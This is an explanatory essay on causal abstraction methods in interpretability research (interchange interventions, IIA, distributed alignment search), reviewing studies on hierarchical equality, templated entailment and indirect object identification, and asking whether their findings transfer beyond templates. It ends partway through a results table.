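# Causal abstraction studies on templated tasks, and whether their findings transfer to other text

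## How causal abstraction is tested, and why the tests use templates

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a proposed algorithm. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's outputs by its internal computations. A researcher writes a small algorithm for some task, proposes which parts of the network hold the algorithm's intermediate results, and overwrites those parts with values the network computed on a different input. If the proposal is right, the algorithm predicts the altered network's output.

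Such a method is needed because inspecting a neural network's parts does little to explain how it works. Anyone with access can read every weight and every activation (the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output). As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers in a sense already have all the low-level causal facts. They still lack an account that a person can follow. An algorithm that works with names, prices or truth values is easy to follow, but it explains the network only if the network really works that way.

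Much of the evidence that networks do work that way comes from templates, which are fixed sentence frames whose blanks researchers fill from word lists. Hardly any ordinary text looks like this. The question here is whether findings made on templates still hold on other text. The definitions come first because the method's main score depends on which inputs researchers choose.

### Swapping values between two inputs

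The proposed algorithm is called the *high-level model* and consists of variables and the rules linking them. An introduction by the method's developers for the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third. The outputs alone cannot confirm this, since adding the numbers in any other order gives the same total.

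An *alignment* pairs each variable of the high-level model with a part of the network's activations. In the addition example, the researcher might pair S1 with one hidden neuron. A language model processes text in layers, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The researcher looks for a variable at a *site*, which is one layer at one token position.

The test is called an *interchange intervention*, and it uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. For example, the base might be (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6). In the high-level model, S1 is 4 on the base, with an output of 9, and S1 is 9 on the source. Running the model on the base again with S1 set to the source's value gives 9 + 5 = 14. Researchers then do the same to the network. They record the hidden neuron's activation on the source, substitute it for that neuron's activation while the network runs on the base, and let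 the later layers compute the output. An output of 14 is evidence that the neuron holds S1. The developers require the network and the high-level model to agree in this way on all inputs for the full claim to hold.

### A worked example: hierarchical equality

Psychologists have long used a task called hierarchical equality to test relational reasoning, and it has become a standard example for causal abstraction. The input is four objects (a, b, c, d). The answer is True if a = b and c = d are both true or both false, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables to record whether each pair is equal, then compares them.

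Take (A, A, B, C) as the base and (D, E, F, F) as the source, and swap in the source's first equality.

| | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | True | False | False |
| Source (D, E, F, F) | False | True | False |
| Base with the source's first equality | False | False | True |

The pair is informative because the unaltered network answers False on both inputs, but the altered run should give True. The altered network would still answer False if the chosen activations had no influence on the output, or if they carried the source's final answer, which is also False.

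This pair of inputs still cannot distinguish the equality algorithm from a rival that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) also considered in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The rival also solves the task perfectly, but its only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, and it does all the comparing in the last step. Under the rival, the swap turns (A, A, B, C) into (D, A, B, C), which has two unequal pairs, so the prediction is again True. The two predictions differ if the source is (D, D, F, F). The equality algorithm then predicts that the answer stays False, because the first pair is equal in both base and source, while the rival still gives (D, A, B, C) and so predicts True.

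So one successful swap settles little, and a researcher's choice of pairs decides which rival algorithms the test can rule out.

### The score and its input set

Researchers run many swaps and count. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

IIA(D) = (1/|D|) · Σ₍b,s₎∈D 1[ network's output on b after the swap from s = high-level model's output on b after the same swap ]

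Here D is a set of pairs, each with a base b and a source s, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they differ. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. With different inputs, IIA is a harder test, and a network with perfect ordinary accuracy can still score lower on it. The Stanford AI Lab introduction recommends IIA because it is more stringent than ordinary accuracy, which can mislead when a network is used in unfamiliar settings.

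The strict definition of causal abstraction covers every input and every intervention, but IIA is measured only on the inputs in D. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make this explicit by including a probability distribution over interventions in their definition of IIA. A score of 95% is therefore incomplete without a description of the pairs it covers.

The choice of input pairs affects the score even within one small task. Suppose that in hierarchical equality each of the four equalities (two in the base, two in the source) is true half the time, independently of the others. The first equality then has the same truth value in the base and the source for half of all pairs, and for those pairs the predicted output is the base's own output. A site with no influence on the output would therefore score 50%. If the test included only those pairs, the same site would score 100%.

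For a toy task, D can include every possible case, but nobody can list every case for English. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand to solve hierarchical equality with three possible objects. This gives 3⁴ = 81 inputs, 81² = 6,561 swaps for either equality variable, and 81³ = 531,441 swaps that replace both variables from two separate sources. Their code checks that the algorithm and the network agree in every case.

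### Learning which part to swap

The remaining difficulty is to find the right part of the network. Earlier studies paired each variable with a group of whole neurons and tried one group after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs that are 0 or 1, using two hidden neurons:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

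h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network outputs True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable makes both variables 1, so the high-level model predicts True. But overwriting the neuron h₁ with its source value gives h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False. On this evidence, the network does not implement the algorithm.

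That conclusion is wrong, because the variable is present but spread over both neurons. The component of the hidden activations along the direction (cos 20°, sin 20°), about (0.94, 0.34), is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, which are the values of x₁. Replacing the base's component with the source's, while keeping the perpendicular component fixed, changes the hidden activations from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). Their sum is now 1.88, so the network outputs True, as predicted.

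In a real network nobody knows the angle. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that the 2023 paper introduced, learns it by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains networks. For a site with d activations, let Q be a matrix of k rows and d columns whose rows are perpendicular to one another and have length one. The rows span a *subspace*, a set of directions usually far smaller than the site as a whole. The intervention is then

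new activation = (I − QᵀQ)·base + QᵀQ·source

where "base" and "source" stand for the site's activations on the two inputs and I is the identity matrix. The first term keeps everything in the base's activations that lies outside the subspace. The second fills the subspace with what the source had there. In the two-neuron example, Q is the single row (0.94, 0.34). When k equals d, QᵀQ is the identity, the first term vanishes, and the formula amounts to swapping all the activations at the site, or *full-vector patching*, which needs no learning.

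To find Q, DAS minimises

Σ₍b,s₎∈D −log P( high-level model's output after the swap | network run on b with the swap from s )

that is, it makes the altered network give as much probability as possible to the output that the high-level model predicts. The network's weights stay frozen, and so does the high-level model. Only Q changes. The researcher still chooses the site and the number of directions k, and usually tries several.

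DAS uses the input set D to choose the subspace, and the researcher uses it again to score that subspace. A direction that tracks the variable only on the sentences in D satisfies the objective as well as one that tracks it on all text.

### Why researchers build templates

Each training example for DAS consists of a base input, a source input, the variable to swap, and the output the network should give after the swap. The high-level model determines that output, so the researcher must know the value of every variable on every input. In a much-studied task called indirect object identification, for example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end in "Mary". The researcher knows which name appears twice because they filled in the template. If the source is the same sentence but with Mary giving the apple, and the variable to swap is the repeated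 name, the altered base should end in "John". A program can produce thousands of such pairs with correct labels. For a paragraph from a news site, a person would have to decide whether the variable has a value at all, and then how the text should continue if the value were different, when often several continuations would be acceptable.

The tokens in the two inputs also have to line up. A site is a layer and a token position, so a swap at the tenth token makes sense only if that token plays the same part in both inputs. Replacing a one-token name with a three-token name shifts every later token by two positions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition between interpretability methods, notes that every name in its version of the Mary-and-John task is a single token for all the models involved.

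Searching many positions at once would avoid the problem, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of positions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked at only one token in their experiment on a language model with 768 activations per token, because of the size of the rotation matrix that DAS has to learn. That matrix has about 590,000 entries for one token and would have about 236 million for twenty tokens taken together.

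The network also has to be good at the task already. If it often fails when left alone, a mismatch after a swap could mean that the proposed algorithm is wrong or that the network made an ordinary mistake, and the score doesn't show which. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained their networks to perfect accuracy before they swapped anything. With a ready-made language model, researchers instead pick tasks it can do. According to the shared-task report, the Mary-and-John task has been studied so much because even small language models reach high accuracy on it. The benchmark's arithmetic task is similarly limited to two numbers of at most two digits each.

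Finally, researchers need an algorithm to test, because DAS finds where a model represents a variable only after they have specified the variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say they chose hierarchical equality partly because it has an obvious symbolic solution. Most of what a language model does with a page of prose has no such solution, or none that anyone has written down.

These requirements are reasonable, because without them nobody could interpret a study's scores. But together they select the inputs on which a simple algorithm is most likely to fit. The DAS paper says that perfect causal abstraction is unlikely in networks trained on "complex empirical tasks".

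### The case against toy tasks, and for them

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper calls much of the field's progress "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He objects that researchers work with "cherrypicked models and tasks", and that methods developed this way may never keep up with the AI systems in use.

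Casper had tried to prevent cherry-picking by setting two puzzles himself instead of letting the solvers choose their own. In the first, solvers had to recover a secret labelling rule from a small image classifier that had learned it. In the second, a one-layer transformer (a minimal version of the architecture behind language models) had learned to label pairs of numbers using an arbitrary formula, which solvers had to recover. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both. The first network contained a clean, explainable mechanism, which Casper counted as a clear win for the field. The second had no such mechanism. It seemed to label each point by interpolating from its neighbours, and the solvers argued that nobody could feasibly read the formula off the network.

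The second result is more troubling for causal abstraction. Researchers testing proposed algorithms will find little in a network that runs nothing like an algorithm, and they will seldom encounter such a network if they choose tasks with obvious algorithms. This is only one case, and Casper concedes that both puzzles were themselves toy problems.

In a forum discussion, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, named explanations that "hold narrowly but break off distribution" (fail on inputs unlike the ones studied) as one of the biggest concerns for interpretability. Olah was writing about causal scrubbing, another way of testing an explanation by replacing activations, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat as a form of causal abstraction. Olah's evidence is an anecdote. Early in Anthropic's history, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking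 only at arithmetic expressions, and immediately found patterns and partial explanations. The explanations failed on the full range of training text, because the components that had seemed to do arithmetic were also doing other things, often as their main function.

Olah describes that investigation as very casual and far less rigorous than the work under criticism, so it shows little about how often this happens. A plausible cause is superposition. Large language models seem to represent more features in their activations than they have neurons, so the features overlap. On a narrow set of inputs, most of the overlapping features stay inactive, and a researcher sees one function where wider text would reveal several.

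Another participant in the same discussion objected that the Mary-and-John task in its exact form was "pretty non-central", based on having skimmed somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. If web text rarely contains the pattern, training on such text would do little to make a language model good at that pattern in particular, and the model's behavior on the task may be a by-product of something broader.

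The usual defence of toy problems is that they let researchers check their methods. A commenter on Casper's post argued that such problems are easy to repeat, open to more people, and able to isolate one difficulty at a time, and that the field can later discard whatever fails to scale. For example, Geiger, Wu and colleagues could see from the weights of the two-neuron network above that the swap failed because of the search, and that the network did contain the algorithm. In a large language model, the same failed swap would have looked like a genuine negative result.

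Casper, writing on the forum as scasper, was not persuaded. He accepted that toy problems have often led to real theories in science, but replied that toy problems in interpretability may be fundamentally easier than real ones. He also argued that the work should by some point have produced tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives, and he saw no clear trend toward such tools in six years of work on circuits.

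The defence seems right about methods, but it supports little else. Recovering a known variable from a hand-built network is a real test of a search procedure. Passing that test gives no reason to think that a variable found in a language model with one sentence frame is also present with another.

Olah distinguishes small networks trained only on a toy task from language models. If a researcher studies the small network over its whole training distribution, there is effectively no other text on which the explanation could fail. A language model has been trained on an enormous range of text, and a template covers only a tiny part of it. Olah might even prefer the small network for this reason, since it is clearer what one has learned from it, though how much it teaches about large models is a separate problem. The doubt about transfer therefore applies most to studies of pretrained language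 models. Even for these models, Olah expects that restricted inputs will allow a lot of progress on understanding that is limited to those inputs.

Some researchers also dispute the premise. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the best-known study of the Mary-and-John task, has replied that the study's explanation "generalises fairly well", and pointed to the adversarial examples it helped the team find. Conmy's claim and Olah's worry are hard to compare because neither researcher specifies what has to generalise.

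### What would have to transfer

A *frozen-alignment test* is the most demanding test of whether an alignment learned on one template transfers to other text. It keeps the whole alignment fixed, including the site and the subspace, and measures IIA on the new inputs. If IIA stays high, the same directions at the same site still play the role of the same variable. Monitoring or changing that variable while a model is in ordinary use requires this kind of transfer, because there will be no labelled pairs from which to learn a new alignment for each new text.

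How much a frozen test shows depends on how new its inputs are. The BlackboxNLP shared task has a private test set with names and objects absent from the public data. A good score there shows that a method's result does not depend on particular names, but it could still depend heavily on the sentence frames. New frames make a harder test, and text not written for the experiment makes a harder one still.

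A *refitted-alignment test* keeps the high-level model but searches for a new alignment on the new inputs. It is easier to pass than the frozen test because the search can also choose the frozen alignment, so a thorough search should do at least as well. When the refit works and the frozen alignment does not, this suggests that the network computes the same variable in both settings but stores it in another layer, at another token, or along other directions. The search could also have found an alignment that works only on the pairs used to fit it, so the score should come from other pairs. Refitting also requires labels, matching tokens and a network that succeeds at the task. These requirements led researchers to use templates originally, so in practice the new inputs are likely to be another template.

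In the weakest form of transfer, only the algorithm carries over. The network might go through the same intermediate steps on the new text, but at different sites and in different subspaces. A failed refit does not rule this out, since the search may have covered the wrong layers or positions. A researcher can get some evidence from behaviour by checking whether the algorithm predicts the network's answers on new inputs, including its wrong answers. Correct answers are poor evidence because different algorithms can produce them. In hierarchical equality, for example, the algorithm that computes both equalities and the one that only stores the first object give the same output on every input, so telling them apart requires a swap.

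## Hierarchical equality and templated entailment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues made such a swap in the 2023 paper that introduced DAS. Their two test cases were hierarchical equality and entailment between sentences. Members of the same group had already studied entailment in 2020 and 2021 with earlier versions of the method. These experiments established causal abstraction as a way to study neural networks. The largest network they used was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and the researchers trained each network for the one task they were studying.

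### Equality between random vectors

The equality network was a plain stack of three layers. Its input was four objects side by side, each a vector, here a short list of random numbers. In the smaller version, each object had four numbers, so the input had 16, as did each hidden layer. The larger version had 32. After training on 1.92 million labelled examples, the network answered all of them correctly, and it made no mistakes on a test set of new vectors.

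The use of random vectors comes from an older dispute over whether neural networks can represent identity. Earlier work had suggested that they could not, which would make them poor models of human relational reasoning. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, tested networks on examples outside the training sample and found that they do learn equality. The networks could also solve the hierarchical task after training only on single pairs. Because the vectors are arbitrary, a network can't rely on a stored list of objects or on features that certain objects share. These results concerned only the networks' answers, not how the networks computed them.

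Geiger, Wu and colleagues compared three high-level models. One computes both equalities. Another computes only whether the first pair is equal and leaves the rest to the last step. The third stores the identity of the first object. DAS used 640,000 examples to learn which directions to swap for each model. The table gives the best IIA across the settings they tried.

| High-level model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Whole neurons, layer 1 |
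|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| First equality only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| First object's identity | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Chance is 0.50, because the researchers balanced the examples between True and False. The perfect score came from the 16-unit network with eight directions for each equality, so the two subspaces together filled the layer. IIA was 0.88 with one direction for each equality and 0.97 with two. The scores drop sharply after the first layer, presumably because the network has by then begun to combine the two equalities into a single answer.

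The best IIA for the first-object model (bottom row) is 0.55, so the swaps ruled out a competing model that ordinary testing could not have ruled out.

The equality model could still be wrong if the subspace that seems to hold "the first pair is equal" actually holds the two objects, which the network compares later. Swapping the subspace would then carry over both objects, and so their equality. To check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues froze the subspace they had found for the first equality and searched inside it for a smaller one that held the first object. IIA stayed at 0.50 or 0.51, which is good evidence that the subspace holds the equality relation and not the objects.

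The whole-neuron column reports the better result of two methods. One slid a window along the layer and tried each group of adjacent neurons, and the other rounded the rotation that DAS had learned to the nearest assignment of whole neurons. Neither comes close to an exhaustive search. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and the window search tried 32 candidates, so the best possible whole-neuron result could be higher than 0.73. Still, a researcher with only these methods would have wrongly rejected the algorithm, as in the two-neuron example.

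DAS also has limits. In the third layer, the window search scored 0.57 for the first equality and DAS scored 0.50, even though DAS could have chosen any group of whole neurons as its subspace. Either gradient descent missed a better subspace, or picking the best of many windows slightly inflated the window search's score. DAS can also push IIA above chance in untrained networks if their hidden layers are wide enough, though not in networks as small as these. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out, in a later account of the equality result, that all of this work relies on the assumption that a linear transformation can reveal the causal structure if it is there.

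### What a new input is when the inputs are random

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) represents each object in its version of the hierarchical equality task as four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Two independently drawn objects almost never match, so every new example contains objects the network has not seen before. The network therefore cannot rely on memorising a fixed list of objects, whereas in most experiments on language it could memorise a list of words.

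The alignment is also unlikely to be overfitted. The main scores are for DAS's training pairs, but there were 640,000 of these, and the rotation for a 32-unit layer has only 1,024 entries. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tracked IIA on unseen examples during training.

All the draws come from the same range, though. Two independently drawn objects agree to within 0.1 on all four numbers only about once in 770 draws, so an unequal pair is nearly always very unequal. Because a network of this kind is a continuous function of its input, it has to give the same answer for two objects that differ by a small enough amount as it would if they were identical. It therefore computes something closer to "roughly the same" than to "the same", but random draws almost never include a pair that would show the difference. On a test set full of near-duplicates, its accuracy and IIA would both fall below 100%.

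So even in the cleanest case on record, the 100% result holds only for a particular range of inputs. This is not much of a weakness, because the network does nothing outside its task and Olah's worry about transfer hardly applies to it. The worry is more relevant to tasks that use sentences.

### A sentence generator with nine slots

Natural language inference is the task of reading two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and deciding whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, built an artificial dataset for this task that later work calls Multiply Quantified NLI, or MQNLI. Every sentence in it fills the same nine slots:

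quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun

The quantifier is "every", "not every", "some" or "no". The negation "does not", the adjectives and the adverb are optional. Each slot for a noun, verb, adjective or adverb has a list of 100 words. A typical item pairs the premise "every baker eats no bread" with the hypothesis "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradicts it. The generator can produce more than 10²⁶ pairs.

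The right answer follows from *natural logic*, a way of drawing inferences directly from phrases. The method lines up the two sentences slot by slot, finds how each phrase in the premise relates to its counterpart in the hypothesis, and combines these relations up a tree. The seven possible relations include equivalence, entailment in either direction, and mutual exclusion. For example, the premise might be "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and the hypothesis "no tall kid does not kick some large rock", where "does not kick some large rock" means that the kid kicks no large rocks.

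| In the premise | In the hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| tall kid | tall kid | equivalent |
| happily kicks | kicks | first entails second |
| rock | large rock | second entails first |
| happily kicks every rock | kicks some large rock | first entails second |
| happily kicks every rock | does not kick some large rock | cannot both be true |
| whole sentence | whole sentence | first entails second |

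The last step uses the two quantifiers. If every tall kid does the first thing, and the first thing rules out the second, then no tall kid does the second.

This tree later served as the high-level model for the network. The researchers had started from the algorithm and generated the sentences to fit it, so they didn't have to guess what algorithm the network might be using.

The researchers also removed most of what makes language hard. Two different nouns in the same slot always count as unrelated, so the task doesn't require knowing that dogs are animals. The 2019 version used arbitrary tokens instead of English words. Without rebalancing, 98% of the pairs would be neutral, so the researchers gave each label a third of the sample. They made these choices to separate the ability to combine "every", "no" and "not" from everything else a reader knows, but the resulting data is very unlike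 ordinary text.

The hardest version of the task has 500,000 training examples. The researchers chose them to cover every input that each step in the tree could receive, which makes the task solvable in principle, but to provide as little other information as possible. Standard networks of the time scored between 47% and 54% on the test set. Two networks with the same structure as the tree scored 80% and 90%.

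### Exact agreement on part of the data

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained two general-purpose networks on this hard version, now with English words. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, got 46% of the test items right, and BERT got 88.5%. The obvious hypothesis was that BERT had learned something like the tree.

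To test it, the researchers took one node of the tree at a time. For the node that covers the object noun phrases ("rock" and "large rock" above), the high-level model has a single intermediate variable, the relation between those two phrases. Everything else feeds directly into the final answer. They looked for this variable in BERT by patching full vectors at hand-picked tokens in each of the first eleven layers. For every site, they took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and ran all one million ordered pairs of base and source.

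Their main result was the largest set of examples on which the alignment held without exception, rather than the average success rate. Each example can be pictured as a point, with a line between two points if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted output. A set of points that are all joined to one another is called a *clique*, and the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network on the examples in a clique. The researchers counted a clique only if at least one swap in it should change the answer, because otherwise a site that the network never uses could qualify.

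The largest clique for the object noun phrase had 383 of the 1,000 examples, at the fourth layer above the premise's second adjective. The largest clique for negation had 214, and those for the other nodes had between 55 and 141. No node in the LSTM had a clique of more than 25.

The figure of 383 out of 1,000 is the size of a clique, not an IIA of 38%. One failed swap keeps two examples out of the same clique, so if one in ten pairs failed at random, the largest clique among 1,000 examples would have only about 70 members. A clique of 383 suggests that the failures cluster, with the alignment working for some kinds of input and failing for others. The clique doesn't show which kinds, because it is a list of examples that the researchers compiled after seeing the results, with no rule for deciding whether a new sentence pair belongs on it. Later methods, such as the one in *Bucketing the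 Good Apples* (2026), are designed to partition inputs in a way that also applies to new ones.

The requirement of one answer-changing swap is also rather weak, given that a clique of 383 contains 146,306 ordered pairs of different examples.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues checked whether a slightly different algorithm would fit better. They built 22 variants of the object-noun-phrase model by dropping one or two of the four words that feed the variable, or by adding another word from elsewhere in the sentences. None produced a larger clique. Dropping both adjectives reduced the clique to 88, but adding the premise's first noun reduced it only to 372, so the test barely distinguishes the proposed algorithm from that variant.

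They also compared the swaps with *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a variable from the activations. Probes could recover the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every site, while swaps succeeded at only a few. Activations can contain information that the network doesn't use, which looks like a strong argument for swapping.

The presence of parts of the tree in BERT is less surprising than it first seems, because BERT's training covered the intermediate steps. For each full example, the researchers added eleven that gave the relation between a pair of phrases, such as "rock" and "large rock". Without these additions, BERT's test accuracy dropped from 88.5% to 54.5%. The researchers were therefore looking for variables whose values they had already trained BERT to report. BERT still had to use those values when it judged whole sentences, which the phrase labels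 alone did not guarantee. The LSTM was trained on the same extra examples and showed almost no sign of the tree.

### Monotonicity and edited sentences

A year earlier, the group had worked with more natural sentences. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) started from SNLI, an existing corpus of sentence pairs with entailment labels. They replaced one noun in a sentence with a more general or more specific one from the lexical database WordNet, then paired the edited sentence with the original. They did this by hand and discarded results that sounded unnatural. The resulting dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), has 2,678 pairs.

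One pair consists of "The three children are not holding plants" and "The three children are not holding flowers". The first sentence entails the second, but not vice versa. Without the "not", the second entails the first instead. About 45% of the pairs contain a negation.

MoNLI falls between templated and ordinary text. Its sentences have no common frame, since they come from a corpus that was not written for this experiment, but each premise differs from its hypothesis by exactly one noun. A three-line algorithm therefore solves the whole dataset by finding the relation between the two nouns, reversing it if there is a negation, and returning the result. Geiger, Richardson and Potts acknowledge that this algorithm just describes how they built the data.

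BERT did not run this algorithm at first. After training on SNLI alone, it got 94.4% of the pairs without negation right but only 2.2% of those with negation, so it was ignoring the word "not" almost completely. That training had given it little practice with negation, since only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences. The researchers then trained BERT further on some of the negated MoNLI pairs. Afterwards it scored 90% on negated pairs whose nouns were absent from that extra training, and it kept its accuracy on SNLI. So BERT had learned something general about negation from the data that the algorithm describes.

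They considered 36 sites for the swaps, twelve layers above each of three tokens. They ran a random sample of swaps at every site and picked the most promising one (the third layer, above the hypothesis's changed noun). They then swapped the full vector at that site for every possible pair of examples, about seven million swaps. The largest exact subset they found had 98 examples, and three more had 63, 47 and 37. Together the four make up 9% of MoNLI.

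The researchers argued that this could not be luck. If each swap had randomised the answer, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 members would be below 10⁻⁸. That is true, but it rules out only purely random responses. Similar sentences tend to respond to swaps in similar ways, and this alone can produce large subsets. The 98 examples use only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the dataset. Geiger, Richardson and Potts read this as a sign that the subset reflects a coherent region of meaning, but it also means that the evidence comes from a small part of the vocabulary.

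The word "partially" in the paper's title seems right. The Stanford AI Lab introduction later described the study as explaining why such models achieve "robust compositional generalization", a stronger claim than 98 of 2,678 examples can support.

The researchers also listed reasons why their search might have missed larger subsets, including that whole vectors could be too coarse a unit. DAS was partly a response to that problem, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues used it to return to MoNLI in 2023. They trained a BERT model to perfect accuracy on the task and searched the activations above the special token at the start of the input, which BERT uses to produce its final answer. In the ninth layer they found one subspace for the relation between the nouns and another for negation, with 256 directions each out of 768. IIA was 100%, and it was still 96% with 64 directions each. When they rounded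 the learned rotation to whole neurons, the score fell to about 50%.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say what caused the jump from 98 examples to 100%. The later one used a different copy of BERT, a different token, a deeper layer, subspaces instead of full vectors, and an average instead of an exact subset.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues then ran the same check on the entailment subspace as on the equality subspace, with the opposite result. Inside the subspace that seemed to hold "the first noun entails the second", they found a smaller one that held the identity of a noun, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. They concluded that the network had stored the two words side by side, in what they called a "data structure", and had not yet computed the relation between them. The swap had given the right answers because moving both words also moves their relation.

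This difference affects transfer. If the subspace holds only the relation, a swap should succeed for any two nouns whose relation the network knows. If it holds the nouns themselves, a swap succeeds only when the later layers can work out the relation for those nouns, so new vocabulary is a much harder test. Distinguishing the two cases required a second search with a second high-level model, because an IIA of 100% was not enough.

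### No test on unedited sentences

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote down an algorithm, generated or edited inputs to fit it, and trained a network until it did well on them. They then looked inside the network for that algorithm, which served as the high-level model. The results show that the method can recover structure where the data were built to contain it. These successes are informative partly because the method did not find its target every time. The LSTM showed almost nothing, the first-object model failed on the equality network, and the entailment variable turned out to be a pair of words.

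None of the three entailment studies scored an alignment on unedited entailment data. Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested their retrained BERT on ordinary SNLI pairs, where it got 90.5% right, but they checked only its answers, without any swaps. In the DAS experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested for noun identity with new sentences, but they made these by putting a different noun into a training sentence, as in "a man is talking to someone in a ...". This turned the sentences MoNLI had borrowed into templates.

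A frozen-alignment test on SNLI would have run into the labelling problem that leads researchers to use templates. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis is "Someone is performing for a crowd". The two sentences differ by more than a single noun, so the variable "relation between the changed nouns" has no value and the high-level model has no output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues write that DAS requires at least a partial causal graph of how the data were generated.

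Some SNLI pairs may differ by only one noun, and a smaller test could have applied the alignment unchanged to those new sentences. The negation variable would have been much harder to test, because only 38 examples in the corpus negate both sentences.

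## Indirect object identification

Researchers studied indirect object identification in an existing language model rather than one they trained for the task, so Olah's worry about narrow explanations fully applies.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019, does the task. Each sentence follows the Mary-and-John pattern, in which one of two names appears twice and the model should supply the other. They made the sentences by filling 15 templates with random single-token names, places and objects.

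On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. This measure is lenient because a third word could still be the most likely continuation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an accuracy of about 91% on a simpler set of templates. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit with its own mix of names, places, objects and templates, reports 79.7%.

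### The position of the repeated name

Wang and colleagues proposed an algorithm with three steps: find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They looked for these steps in GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They replaced parts of the computation with values from sentences naming three unrelated people, then measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell.

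The circuit found for this task has 26 attention heads. Some detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Others carry that information to the last token. A third group, the *name movers*, then attends to "Mary" rather than "John" and copies "Mary" to the output. With the other heads held at their average values, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. The account is incomplete, since a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

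The name movers receive a *token signal*, which identifies the repeated name, and a *position signal*, which indicates where that name first appeared. The position signal has the larger effect and became the main target for DAS. The high-level model of this signal has one variable, P, which is 1 if the repeated name came first in the opening clause and 2 if it came second. The model outputs the name in the other position.

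| | P | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | 2 | Mary |
| Source: "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Alice gave a drink to" | 1 | Tom |
| Base with the source's P | 1 | John |

A successful swap makes the model give the wrong answer, "John". If the site had no influence, the answer would stay "Mary", and if it held the final answer, the swap would produce "Tom".

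P has a clear value only when exactly one name repeats. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name too, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

### Two directions at layer 8

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for P along a single direction at the last token. They tried two sites in layer 8 (counting from 0), between the heads that write the position signal and the name movers that read it. One was the residual stream, the running total that every component reads from and adds its output to. The other was the hidden neurons of the layer's MLP, which processes each token separately. Wang's team had found no significant contribution from this MLP, so a direction that seemed to hold P there would be suspicious.

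The study trained DAS on two templates and tested it on a third, with new names, places and objects. This is a frozen-alignment test on a new sentence frame, but the new frame is not very different. All three templates begin with "Then," followed by the two names, so the names always fall on the third and fifth tokens.

The two sentences in each test pair differed only in the order of the names, so every swap should have changed the answer to the repeated name. A site with no influence would therefore score 0%, not 50% as in hierarchical equality. Besides IIA, the researchers measured the drop in the model's preference:

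drop = 1 − (log-odds after the swap) / (log-odds before the swap)

The log-odds compare the right name with the repeated one. A drop of 0% means no change, and a drop above 100% means the average preference has reversed.

| What was swapped at layer 8 | Drop in preference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, full vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
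| The same direction, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| MLP, full vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
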